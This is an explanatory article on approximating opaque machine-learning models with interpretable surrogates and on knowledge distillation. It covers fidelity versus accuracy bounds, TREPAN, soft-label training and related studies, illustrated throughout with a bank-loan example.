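# Approximating opaque models with interpretable ones, and training opaque models that keep an interpretable model's explanations

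## What it means to approximate an opaque model with an interpretable one

An opaque model is a machine-learning model whose steps from input to output people cannot follow. Large neural networks are the usual example. They compute each output from millions or billions of learned numbers, and a person can learn almost nothing from those numbers about why an input led to its output. An interpretable model, such as a short list of rules, is simple enough for a person to follow. Opaque models are often more accurate, so researchers have looked for ways to pair the two. One way is to train an interpretable model to imitate an existing opaque one. Another is to start from an interpretable model and train a more accurate opaque one, while trying to keep the interpretable model's explanations true of the new model.

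Suppose a bank has trained a neural network on its past loans to take in some forty facts about an applicant and output "approve" or "reject". Burkart and Huber note in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) that applicants who get a loan will probably never ask for a detailed explanation, but those the bank turns down will want the reasons. So the bank's analysts run the network on many applicants, record the outputs, and fit a short decision tree to them. The tree is a handful of yes-or-no tests (do debts exceed 40% of income? did the applicant miss a payment last year?), and every path through it ends in "approve" or "reject". An interpretable model that imitates an opaque one like this is called a surrogate. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. The model that supplies the outputs (here, the network) is the teacher, and the model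 that learns from them (here, the tree) is the student.

Suppose instead that the bank has only the tree. Its loan officers know it by heart after years of use, but it makes too many mistakes. The analysts could train a network first on the tree's outputs and then on real repayment records, which makes the tree the teacher. They want to keep giving applicants the tree's reasons. Any part of the tree's account that is still true of the trained network is a retained explanation.

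Neither "opaque" nor "interpretable" has a precise boundary. Burkart and Huber therefore fix a set of permitted models in advance, such as all decision trees of depth 3, and call a model interpretable if it belongs to the set. According to Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, researchers recognise only trees, rules and linear models as interpretable, and usually use size as a proxy for how hard a model is to follow. Size matters because nobody can follow a tree with four thousand leaves. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, adds that even a model with a simple formula may be a black box if its owner keeps it secret.

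### Where the idea came from

Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces the first attempts to the end of the 1980s, when Gallant built expert systems with a neural network as the knowledge base and wrote a routine that extracted if-then rules from a simple network to explain its inferences. Rule extraction became a field during the 1990s. Some of its algorithms derived rules from each unit inside a network and then combined them. Others fitted rules to the network's inputs and outputs alone. One of these was TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik introduced in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* and which grows a decision tree by querying the network.

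A second line of work aimed instead to make models smaller and faster. Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) wanted to replace large collections of models with ones that could run where memory or computing power was limited, such as in hearing aids. They called this model compression. By the mid-2010s it was commonly known as knowledge distillation, and developers now use it to make cheaper versions of large language models. The student is usually another neural network, as opaque as its teacher. Distillation produces a readable model only when the student is a type of model that people can read.

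### Accuracy, fidelity and explanatory power

The bank could want three different things from its tree. Accuracy is how often a model's output matches the truth, here whether the applicant would in fact repay. Fidelity is how closely one model's outputs match another's. Zhou's definitions make the parallel plain. Write f(x) for the opaque model's output on input x, g(x) for the interpretable model's, and h(x) for the correct answer. Then

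accuracy of g = share of inputs with g(x) = h(x)

fidelity of g to f = share of inputs with g(x) = f(x)

A surrogate can have high fidelity and poor accuracy, since a good imitation of a bad model is also a bad model.

Both numbers depend on the test inputs, which people often don't specify. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) therefore defines fidelity as agreement under a stated distribution of inputs. Burger also uses predicted probabilities, because decisions alone can hide how close a case was. A network that gives one applicant a 0.51 probability of repaying and another 0.99 may approve both, though it nearly refused the first. For models that output probabilities, Burger measures infidelity as the average squared difference between the surrogate's probability and the original's.

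The third, explanatory power, is how well the interpretable model helps a person explain and predict what the opaque model does, including on new inputs and after someone alters the opaque model's internals. It is the hardest to quantify. Tests for it exist, but none is as simple as counting how often the two models agree.

### How far accuracy and fidelity can drift apart

Simple counting ties the first two together. Run both models on the same set of cases and sort the cases into four groups: both models right, only the opaque model right (call the number of these b), only the interpretable model right (c), and both wrong. The two models share the cases that both get right, so their totals of correct answers differ by b − c. Every case counted in b or c is a disagreement, because one output matches the truth and the other does not. The difference b − c therefore cannot be larger, in either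 direction, than the number of disagreements. Dividing by the number of cases gives

| accuracy of f − accuracy of g | ≤ 1 − fidelity

In words, the accuracies of two models differ by at most the share of inputs on which the models disagree.

If the network is right about 900 of 1,000 loan applicants and the tree agrees with the network on 920, the two models disagree on 80. There are only two possible outputs, so exactly one model is right in each disagreement. If the network is right in all 80, the tree is right about 900 − 80 = 820 applicants. If the tree is right in all 80, which is possible because the network makes 100 errors, the tree is right about 900 + 80 = 980. So a tree with 92% fidelity to this network can have an accuracy anywhere from 82% to 98%. If the disagreements split evenly, the tree is right about 900 applicants, the same number as the network, but 80 people still get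 a different decision.

Craven and Shavlik's results for TREPAN show where real models land in that range.

| Task | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Accuracy gap (points) | Disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 2.7 | 5.9% |
| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 90.6% | 87.6% | 3.0 | 14.3% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 2.7 | 7.6% |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 1.4 | 4.1% |

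The gap is well inside the bound in all four tasks. The promoter task has two possible answers, so b + c = 14.3% and b − c = 3.0%. Solving for b and c shows that the tree was wrong where the network was right on a little under 9% of sequences, and right where the network was wrong on a little under 6%. The 3-point gap alone would make the tree look like a much closer copy of the network than it was.

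The bound is loose enough that a surrogate can do better or worse than a simple model trained directly on the data. Craven and Shavlik's trees did better. On heart disease, TREPAN reached 81.8%, while C4.5, a standard tree-growing algorithm that never saw the network, reached 71.0%. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found that some linear surrogates for networks that predict numbers had high fidelity but were less accurate than linear models fitted directly to the data. These surrogates matched most of what the network did but missed the part that made it more accurate than a linear model.

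For numerical outputs, the counting argument uses distances instead of counts. A surrogate's error on a case is at most the opaque model's error plus the distance between the two models' outputs. *Explainable AI by BAPC* (2021) proves a similar bound for a setup in which an opaque model corrects a simple one and a surrogate then approximates the correction. The theorem bounds the probability that the result differs from the truth by more than a chosen margin, and the bound loosens as either the opaque model's remaining error or the surrogate's infidelity grows.

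The bound also limits how far a more accurate model can keep the old model's explanations. Suppose the bank's old tree is right on 850 of 1,000 applicants and the network that the analysts trained from it is right on 900. The 50 extra correct answers must come from applicants on whom the models differ, so the models disagree on at least 5% of cases. For each of those applicants, the tree predicts the network's output incorrectly, and a loan officer who read out the tree's reasons would be explaining a decision that the bank did not make. The disagreement could be as high as 25%, if the two models never err on the same applicant. The analysts could add branches to the tree to cover the difference, but they would then be explaining the network with a new, larger tree.

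### Why agreement does not show shared reasoning

Rudin objects to surrogates, arguing that an explanation with 90% fidelity is wrong 10% of the time and that nobody can trust an explanation that might be wrong. The bank can partly solve this problem by running both models on each applicant and withholding the tree's reasons when the outputs differ. This does not address Rudin's other objection, that the reasons may be false even when the outputs match.

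Suppose nearly all the bank's applicants under 25 have held an account for less than three years, and nearly all the older ones for longer. The network's output depends on age, but the tree tests how long the applicant has held an account. The two agree almost perfectly on the applicants in the bank's files, so the bank falsely tells young people it turned them down for having a new account. When a 50-year-old who has just moved to the country opens an account and applies, the two models disagree. Distribution shift, a difference between the inputs used to fit or test a model and those it receives later, tends to expose such mismatches, but only after people have relied on the explanation.

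Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that this does not follow. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a linear surrogate can depend on race even if the model it approximates uses only age and criminal history. The surrogate therefore could not show whether COMPAS itself depends on race.

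Two models can also agree often simply because both are accurate. Two yes-or-no models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of cases, however they work, and if their errors are independent they agree on 82%. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, describe how common it is for models to perform almost equally well while relying on different features, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. A fidelity score is easier to judge next to a baseline. Burger proposes dividing the surrogate's disagreement with the original by that of a simple reference predictor and subtracting the result from one, so that a score of zero means the surrogate did no better than the reference.

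An interpretable model that matches an opaque model's output on every possible input may still compute that output differently. For example, a program can multiply two small numbers by repeated addition or by looking the answer up in a stored table, and the outputs are identical. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) calls this functional equivalence, the weakest kind of equivalence, since infinitely many algorithms share the same outputs on any finite set of inputs. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) draws the same distinction using terms from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same function, and strongly equivalent only if they also use the same algorithm on the same functional architecture.

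*The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) constructs two systems that have exactly the same probability for every output at a fixed delay after the input. One is a network of four noisy units with feedback loops, and the other is a chain in which signals only move forward. A measure of how far the parts work as an integrated whole is 0.28 bits for the first and zero for the second. Setting the input and reading the output at that delay cannot distinguish the two systems, however many trials are run. Recording from a single internal unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording from all four units does so in about four.

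Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which two models reach their outputs by corresponding internal steps, and evidence for it has to come from inside the models or from assumptions about them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly distinguishes behavioural interpretability, which works from pairs of inputs and outputs, from mechanistic interpretability, which works from a model's internal computations. How much mechanistic faithfulness matters depends on the use. A high-fidelity tree is enough if the bank only wants to forecast the network's decisions on next month's applicants, and they resemble last month's. Someone who has to explain a decision to an applicant, or predict the effects of altering the network, needs more than high fidelity.

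### One decision or all of them

The bank's tree is a whole-model surrogate, meant to match the network on every applicant. The analysts can also build a surrogate for a single case. They take one rejected applicant, vary the facts on the application slightly, run the network on the variants, and fit a very simple model to the outputs. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) describes the trade-off. A linear model is unlikely to match a complicated network everywhere, but it can match well over a small enough region without becoming more complicated. However, the explanation then holds only for applicants similar to that one, and the next applicant may need a different explanation.

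It is hard to decide how close to a case counts as near. Burger fitted single-case surrogates to a small network at 50 points close to its decision boundary. The average squared disagreement between surrogate and network was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood of each point, but about twice as large, 0.1094, within a short distance of the point, where the explanation was meant to apply.

### Explaining a model or taking its place

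Zhou noticed that people who extract rules from a network may want either to understand the network or to replace it, and that these purposes conflict. When the network is wrong about a loan applicant, a tree cannot both match the network (fidelity) and give the right answer (accuracy). The tree should copy the mistake if it is meant to explain the network, but not if the lender will use it in the network's place. Bewley (2020) argues in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* that a surrogate meant to explain is a scientific instrument for examining the original, and that it is a bad result if the surrogate is more accurate than the original, since it may hide the original's faults.

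*When stakes are high* (2020) describes a surrogate that replaces an opaque pricing model in an insurer's production system. The surrogate is a generalized linear model, a type of formula. Because it replaces the opaque model, the evaluation first measures how much accuracy is lost, and then fidelity. Rudin would often skip the opaque model altogether. For example, a three-rule model that uses only age and number of past crimes predicts re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

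When the bank trains a network from its tree, it uses the network to make decisions and still uses the tree to explain them. Fidelity is again the measure to track, but the analysts can now raise it by changing the network as well as the tree.

The choice of purpose matters even more when a model's outputs affect its later inputs, as they do when it steers a car. A small disagreement between the two models changes the car's position and therefore the next input, and these differences build up until the car is in situations the original never met. The accuracy bound doesn't apply here, because it assumes that both models face the same cases. In an experiment Bewley reports, decision trees were trained to imitate driving programs. The largest trees matched the originals on more than 99.9% of held-out cases, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

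## How an opaque model's outputs train an interpretable one

In the simplest form of distillation, the bank's analysts record only the network's "approve" or "reject" for each applicant and fit the tree to those decisions. This discards most of the network's output. A classifier usually computes one number per class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The decision alone is called a hard label, and the set of probabilities is called a soft label. Most of the methods below use soft labels.

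### Soft labels and the combined loss

Suppose the network sorts applicants into three classes: those who will repay on time, those who will repay late, and those who will never repay. The soft-label formula is

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the logit for class i, q_i is the resulting probability, and the sum runs over all three classes. T is the temperature, a positive number that the analysts choose. For an applicant with logits of 4, 2 and 0, the formula gives:

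| | On time | Late | Never |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T = 1 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| T = 2 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| T = 4 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

The ranking of the classes stays the same at every temperature. Higher temperatures enlarge the small probabilities, so differences among the unlikely classes have more effect on the student.

Training then minimises a loss, a number that grows as the student's outputs move away from their targets. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, set out the standard version, which Hinton and colleagues proposed in 2015:

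loss = α × (misfit to the true label) + (1 − α) × (misfit to the teacher)

misfit to the true label = −ln p

misfit to the teacher = −T² Σ_i t_i ln s_i

Here p is the student's probability for the correct class at temperature 1, and t_i and s_i are the teacher's and student's probabilities for class i at temperature T. The weight α balances the two terms, and at α = 0 the student learns only from the teacher. The factor T² keeps the teacher's influence from shrinking as the temperature rises.

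Suppose the applicant repaid on time, and the student's logits are 3, 0 and 0. The student gives the correct class a probability of 0.91, so the first term is only 0.09, and reducing it further would lower "late" and "never" equally. At T = 2 the student's probabilities are 0.691, 0.154 and 0.154, while the teacher's are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The second term is 3.48, and it would be 3.33 if the student matched the teacher. The true label doesn't indicate which of the two wrong classes was more likely, but to close the gap with the teacher, training has to raise "late" and lower "never".

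An ordinary decision tree has no weights to adjust in small steps, so it cannot be trained on this loss the way a neural network is. In *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation*, Liu, Wang and Matwin (2018) instead fit the tree to the teacher's logits. At high temperatures, minimising the teacher term is roughly the same as minimising the squared difference between the two models' logits, which standard tree-growing algorithms can do. At each step, the algorithm picks the yes-or-no test that leaves the teacher's logits most alike within each of the two resulting groups. Each leaf stores the average logits of its examples, and the tree predicts the class with the highest average.

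### What the teacher adds to the data

Most of the benefit of a teacher's soft labels comes from the particular probabilities the teacher assigns, not from softness alone. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025) compared these labels with label smoothing, which softens labels without a teacher by taking a little probability from the correct class and spreading it evenly over the others. The comparison used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. With a tenth of the training images, a network trained on true labels was 35.4% accurate. Label smoothing added 0.4 percentage points and a teacher's soft labels added 25.5. With all the images, the network trained on true labels was 74.4% accurate, and the gains were 0.5 and 2.1 points. Some of the 25.5-point gain probably came from the teacher having trained on all the images, while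 the student had only a tenth of them.

A teacher can also smooth out the effects of chance events on the labels. An applicant with excellent finances may default after a serious illness, and a tree fitted to the true labels may grow a branch for that one case. The network's output for the same applicant reflects many similar applicants, most of whom repaid. *Multihop* (Dhurandhar and Pedapati, 2021) describes distillation as trading some fidelity to the original labels for a smoother target.

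Finally, the teacher can label inputs for which nobody has the true answer, including invented ones. TREPAN grew its trees by querying a network in this way. Stanton and colleagues trained a small network on 200 images of handwritten digits, then used it to label up to several hundred thousand more images of handwriting. With enough of these images, a student of identical design matched the teacher's predictions on over 99% of test digits. Invented inputs have to be plausible, however. In a harder task with photographs, adding random noise or images from outside the task made the student less accurate and less faithful to the teacher. Likewise, the bank's analysts would gain little from the network's prediction for a 19-year-old with thirty years of employment.

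### Changing which examples count

Some methods keep the true labels and use the opaque model to weight each training example. *Improving Simple Models with Confidence Profiles* (Dhurandhar, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2018) introduced one called ProfWeight. It attaches probes to several layers of a trained network. Each probe is a linear classifier that predicts the correct class from the values at its layer. The method drops any probe that is less accurate than the simple model, then weights each example by the remaining probes' average confidence in the correct class. If three probes remain and their confidences for one applicant are 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, the applicant's weight is 0.87. An applicant whose correct class becomes clear only in the network's last layers, with confidences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, gets a weight of 0.4. Training with these weights makes the simple model use less of its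 limited capacity on examples it would probably get wrong anyway.

Dhurandhar and colleagues tested ProfWeight in a chip factory, where engineers wanted a decision tree to predict whether an etching step would remove too little metal, too much, or the right amount. They had 5,104 measurements on each of about 100,000 wafers, and tested on the most recent 30%. The network's accuracy was 91.2%, and an ordinary tree's was 74.3%. Distillation with soft labels raised the tree's accuracy to only 75.6%, even after they tried ten temperatures. ProfWeight raised it to 87.3%. Weighting the training examples by the confidence of the network's final layer alone gave 77.1%, because an accurate network is close to certain about nearly every example by that layer, so the weights barely differ.

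The gain in accuracy from 75.6% to 87.3% is large, although it comes from a single factory's data. But the tree never receives the network's answers, and the procedure doesn't reward it for copying the network's mistakes, so ProfWeight is better suited to replacing the network than to explaining it.

Ghose and Ravindran (2019), in *Learning Interpretable Models Using an Oracle*, also keep the true labels, but they choose the training examples according to how uncertain the opaque model (their "oracle") is about each one. They define uncertainty as

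u = 1 − (largest class probability − second-largest class probability)

For the applicant above, at T = 1, this is 1 − (0.867 − 0.117) = 0.25. Ghose and Ravindran use a search procedure to find the best mix of certain and uncertain cases, rather than simply training on the most uncertain ones, which tend to lie near the boundary between classes. The procedure draws a sample according to some distribution over uncertainty, trains the small model on it, scores the model on held-out data, adjusts the distribution and repeats. It tunes only seven numbers, however many facts describe each case. The best samples generally combined very uncertain cases with very certain ones.

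Across 13 datasets, the gains were largest for the smallest models. On a task of recognising distorted capital letters, the method raised the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that counts every class equally) by a relative 34% for trees of depth 4 and 2% for trees of depth 10. Ghose and Ravindran report no gains below zero, reasoning that the search could always return to the original data, but this would hide any cases where the new sample did harm. For trees, the learned mix had a modest advantage over picking the most uncertain cases, winning 52% to 61% of comparisons with a given oracle.

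### When imitation helps and when it hurts

Liu and colleagues tested their logit-trained trees on handwritten digits and on the board game Connect-4, where the trees predict a game's outcome from a position. The table compares them with ordinary trees of the same depth, grown by whichever of two standard methods did better.

| Tree depth | Digits, ordinary | Digits, distilled | Connect-4, ordinary | Connect-4, distilled |
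| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 68.5% | 71.2% | 68.4% | 69.4% |
| 8 | 80.1% | 81.3% | 67.5% | 70.7% |
| 10 | 84.5% | 86.6% | 70.4% | 73.4% |

The distilled tree was more accurate than the ordinary trees at every depth from 6 to 10. Liu and colleagues report an improvement of about 1 to 5 points, but the upper end comes from comparisons with the weaker ordinary tree. The gains over the better one were 0.8 to 3.2 points. The teachers were right on 99.3% of digits and 86.6% of Connect-4 positions, and the best tree on each task was about 13 points less accurate. By the accuracy bound, the digit tree must also have disagreed with its teacher on at least about 13% of images.

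Imitation did harm in one of Eshbaugh's tests of linear surrogates. His measure of fidelity, the linearity score, is

λ = 1 − (average squared difference between network and surrogate) / (variance of the network's outputs)

The surrogate is the linear model that best fits the network. A score of 1 means the surrogate reproduces the network's outputs exactly, and a score of 0 means it does no better than always predicting the network's average output. Replacing the network's outputs with the true values in this formula gives R², a common measure of accuracy for numerical predictions.

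On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the network had an R² of 0.87 and a linear model fitted directly to the data had 0.78. The linear surrogate matched the network closely, with λ = 0.92, but its R² was only 0.67. Eshbaugh refers to several cases where a surrogate did worse than a directly fitted linear model, but the published figures show this for only this one of his three datasets. On another dataset, a synthetic curve y = x sin(x) plus noise that no straight line can fit, the network had an R² of 0.98, while λ and both linear models' R² were about −0.01.

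His third dataset was California house prices. He trained on the middle 80% of incomes and tested on that range and both ends. Fidelity was about 0.65 both within the training range and among the highest incomes, but the surrogate's typical error was 0.199 larger than the network's within the range and 0.086 smaller among the highest incomes.

The tree and insurance results are compatible because linear regression and tree-growing leave different amounts of room for a teacher to help. Given enough data, ordinary linear regression already finds the linear model with the smallest average squared error. Fitting the network's outputs instead gives that same model plus the best linear fit to the network's errors. If all the fits use the same data, then

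surrogate's squared error = direct model's squared error + mean square of the linear part of the network's errors

The last term can't be negative, so a linear surrogate can at best match a linear model trained directly on the data. For the insurance data, as shares of the variance, the equation is 0.33 = 0.22 + 0.11. The network's total error was 0.13, so 0.11 of that would have to follow linear trends, which would be odd because a simple correction could have removed them. The size of the loss may be due more to this network, or to how the surrogate was fitted and tested, than to distillation in general.

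The usual algorithms for growing trees, by contrast, choose one split at a time without looking ahead, so they seldom find the best tree of a given depth, and the deeper splits rest on few examples. Ghose and Ravindran argue that this shortfall makes it possible to improve a small model without enlarging it. Dhurandhar and Pedapati give a simple example of the same principle. They fitted a straight line to the outputs of a more complicated curve, using a loss that gives outliers less weight, and then measured the line's ordinary squared error. Fitting the line to an intermediate, smoother curve instead cut that error by more than half. When they fitted the line by minimizing ordinary squared error, using the intermediate curve made little difference.

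A teacher's own errors limit what any student can gain. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, write the relationship as an identity. Let E stand for half the average squared difference between two models' outputs. Then

E(truth, student) − E(teacher, student) = E(truth, teacher) + average of (truth − teacher) × (teacher − student)

If the student copies the teacher perfectly, the last term is zero and the student's error equals the teacher's. Hara and Hino analysed a mathematical model in which the truth depends on a factor that the teacher leaves out. Strengthening that factor raised the student's true error but did not change the course of its training or its fidelity, so measuring fidelity alone would not have revealed the problem. Analysts who have some true labels can tell whether to change the teacher or the student. If the student has high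 fidelity but poor accuracy, they need a better teacher. If its fidelity is low, they may need a larger student.

### Students that fail to match their teachers

A larger student does not always solve the problem. Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, found that the largest and most accurate teachers could produce worse students, which disagreed with their teachers more often. They concluded that the students were too small to imitate such teachers. Stanton and colleagues ruled out that explanation in their own tests by giving the student the same design as the teacher, so that a perfect copy was possible. The student still agreed with the teacher on fewer than 80% of CIFAR-100 test images, even after they added 50,000 artificial images to the training data.

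They then asked whether the student had too few labelled examples or whether training was failing to fit the ones it had. Training on more varied images helped only slightly. With the best recipe, the student reached 86% agreement with a more accurate teacher made of five networks. Students trained to imitate a completely different teacher often agreed with this teacher nearly as well as its own students did, so a large part of the agreement came from both models being right.

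In an experiment with a smaller network, student and teacher agreed on only 79% of even the training images after a normal training run, and on 83% after a run more than sixteen times as long. Stanton and colleagues then started the student from a blend of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's weights made up 25% or less of the blend, training reached a poor solution. At 37.5%, agreement rose to nearly 100%. The student could therefore copy the teacher faithfully, but training found that copy only when it started close to the teacher's weights.

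Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, looked at what the mismatches had in common. In most of their image and language tasks, students exaggerated the teacher's confidence levels. Where the teacher's confidence was low, the student's was often even lower, and in many language tasks the student's confidence was higher where the teacher's was already high. The researchers attribute this to gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights in small steps. Gradient descent learns the strongest patterns in the data first, and training usually stops before it has fully learned the weaker ones.

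Distillation applies this bias toward strong patterns twice. Suppose a teacher's weight on a strong pattern gets 99% of the way to its final value before training stops, and its weight on a weak pattern gets 50% of the way. A student trained equally long on the teacher's outputs gets about 98% of the way (0.99 × 0.99) on the strong pattern but only 25% (0.5 × 0.5) on the weak one. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that this effect occurs in linear regression with early stopping and observed it in small neural networks. It can make the student more accurate than its teacher, because weak patterns are often noise.

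Even when distillation succeeds, a student's fidelity (its agreement with the teacher) and its accuracy do not always rise together. When Stanton and colleagues used a single network as the teacher, raising the student's fidelity lowered its accuracy. When they used three networks together, which were considerably more accurate than the student, higher fidelity came with slightly higher accuracy. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between agreement and performance in language models, and a negative one on two sets of arithmetic problems. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) compared distilled students with control models that had the same starting weights and saw the data in the same order, and found only weak agreement between student and teacher.

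These students were neural networks, and the lessons apply to some interpretable students better than others. Linear regression has an exact solution, so if a linear surrogate fits its teacher badly on the training inputs, no other linear model would fit them well. A tree that fits badly may be too small, or its training algorithm may have missed a better tree of the same size. The bank's analysts can first check how often the tree agrees with the network on the applicants used to fit it. If agreement is high there but low on new applicants, training the tree on more inputs labelled by the network should help. If agreement is low even on the applicants used to fit the tree, they need a different tree or a better way to search for one.

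## Extracting decision trees, rules and additive models

A decision tree runs short of data as it grows. If 1,000 loan applicants enter a tree and each test splits them in half, a test on the fifth level is based on only about 60 applicants. When the tree is meant to imitate a neural network, analysts can invent more applicants and have the network label them. They then have to decide which applicants to invent, and check whether a second batch would give the same tree.

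### How TREPAN grows a tree

Craven and Shavlik designed TREPAN to work first on the parts of the tree that differ most from the network. The algorithm starts with a single node and keeps a list of nodes that it could split next. It gives each a priority:

priority = reach × (1 − fidelity)

Reach is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is measured only on those inputs. A node's priority is therefore the estimated share of all inputs that reach it and get a different answer from the tree than from the network. Suppose 40% of applicants reach one node, where the tree matches the network 95% of the time, and 10% reach another, where it matches 70% of the time. The priorities are 0.02 and 0.03, so TREPAN splits the second node first.

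TREPAN uses at least 1,000 examples to choose each split. If too few training examples reach the node, it generates the rest. It draws a random value for each feature from that feature's distribution in the training data, restricted to values that satisfy the tests on the path to the node (say, debts above 40% of income and no missed payment). The network then labels the generated applicants. Because TREPAN draws each feature separately, it can generate a 19-year-old with thirty years of employment. Some splits may therefore reflect the network's outputs for impossible applicants.

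The splits have an unusual form called m-of-n, in which at least m of n listed conditions must hold. For example, a 2-of-3 split might require at least two of the following: debts above 40% of income, a missed payment, and less than a year in the job. An ordinary tree needs five nodes to express the same test. TREPAN starts with the best single condition and adds others, either keeping m the same or raising it by one each time, until no addition makes the split better at separating the network's outputs.

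A node becomes a leaf once queries show, with 95% confidence, that the network gives the same output for at least 95% of the inputs reaching that node. Craven and Shavlik also limited each tree to 15 internal nodes, the number in a full tree of depth four. The table compares the results with those of C4.5, the standard algorithm for learning trees from the data alone.

| Task | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | C4.5 nodes | TREPAN nodes | TREPAN conditions |
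| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart disease | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 | 20.8 |
| Promoters | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 | 23.8 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 | 36.0 |
| Congressional voting | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 | 20.8 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate on all four tasks, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. The m-of-n splits cannot fully explain this advantage, because ID2-of-3, which grows trees with the same kind of split directly from the data, was less accurate than TREPAN on every task. ID2-of-3's protein-coding tree also had 455 conditions, compared with 36 in TREPAN's.

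Node counts understate the size of TREPAN's trees, because one m-of-n split can contain several conditions, while each C4.5 node has only one. Measured by number of conditions, TREPAN's trees were larger than C4.5's on the heart disease and promoters datasets and about the same size on voting. Craven and Shavlik used size as a stand-in for readability and did not test whether people could follow the trees.

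### Drawing more plausible inputs

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, first estimate which combinations of feature values are likely by describing the training data as overlapping clusters, each with its own average and spread for every feature. If one cluster holds young applicants with short careers and another holds older applicants with long ones, a 19-year-old with thirty years of employment becomes very improbable. Features still vary independently within a cluster, so the method captures only relationships that the clusters reflect.

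To sample at a node, the algorithm turns the tests on the path into a lower and an upper limit for each feature. It calculates how much of each cluster lies within the limits, picks a cluster with probability proportional to that amount, and draws every feature from the permitted part of that cluster's range, so all the samples reach the node. An older method, born-again trees, samples from the whole distribution and discards whatever doesn't reach the node. If one applicant in a thousand reaches it, the older method has to draw about a million to keep a thousand.

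Bastani and colleagues tested their trees on a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote. The forest classified 578 patients as at high or low risk of diabetes from 384 facts about their diagnoses, prescriptions and demographics. The new trees matched the forest better than born-again trees did, and better than trees from CART, another standard algorithm, at every size tested. They also beat CART on all twelve other pairings of a dataset with a model, often by a little. For classifiers, the comparison used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. Measured against a forest's outputs, CART scored 0.945 and the new trees 0.957 on breast cancer data, while on a set of only 97 prostate cancer patients CART scored 0.818 and the new trees 0.900.

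The diabetes forest predicted patients' real diagnoses poorly, with an F1 score of 0.24, so the tree extracted from it is better evidence about the forest than about diabetes.

The other main experiment used a controller that pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top. The extracted tree's output depended on the cart's position, even though the physics is the same everywhere along the track. Bastani and colleagues suggest that the simulation always started in much the same place, so position and speed were closely correlated and the controller could use either. If so, the controller may fail when the cart starts somewhere else. The tree also treated left and right differently, probably because the pole usually began by falling to the left.

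### What people learned from the trees

Bastani and colleagues also recruited 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning and asked them questions about two surrogates for the diabetes forest. One was a 31-node tree, and the other was a rule list, a chain of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies gives the output. The students answered more accurately with the tree, although it was much larger. When asked which parts of the model mattered for patients with a certain condition or medication, 91% were right with the tree and 65% with the list. In a rule list, the sixth rule applies only to people the first five missed, so readers must keep all five in mind. On the cart and pole, the students did about equally well with a 15-node tree and an unordered set of rules.

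These scores measure how well the students understood the surrogates. Bastani and colleagues checked separately whether the surrogates gave the right answers about the original models. On the four diabetes questions they could check, the tree agreed with the forest on all four and the rule list agreed on three. For the controller, both surrogates gave the right answer to every question, including the ones about symmetry. These results are reassuring, but they cover only a handful of questions.

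The diabetes tree also exposed a fault in the forest. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree put those with any of several minor diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, at low risk and the rest at high risk. A physician told the researchers that these conditions have no known connection to diabetes, and suggested that patients with these diagnoses had probably seen a doctor in the past year, who might have told them how to lower their risk. Consistent with this, patients in this group with no earlier visit had a higher risk of diabetes than those with one.

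Bastani and colleagues confirmed that the pattern was in the forest as well as the tree. A hospital that used the forest to decide who needs preventive care might therefore withdraw care from patients who were at low risk only because they were receiving it. Ranking features by overall importance would not have revealed the problem, because none of the diagnoses was among the forest's top 40.

### Why an extracted tree can change

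Tree-growing algorithms pick the split that scores best on the sample they have. When two splits score almost the same, a new sample can reverse their order, and a different split at the top can change the splits below it. Using different samples, a bank's analysts might extract two trees from the same network with equal fidelity, one that splits first on debts and another that splits first on missed payments. The two trees would give a rejected applicant different reasons.

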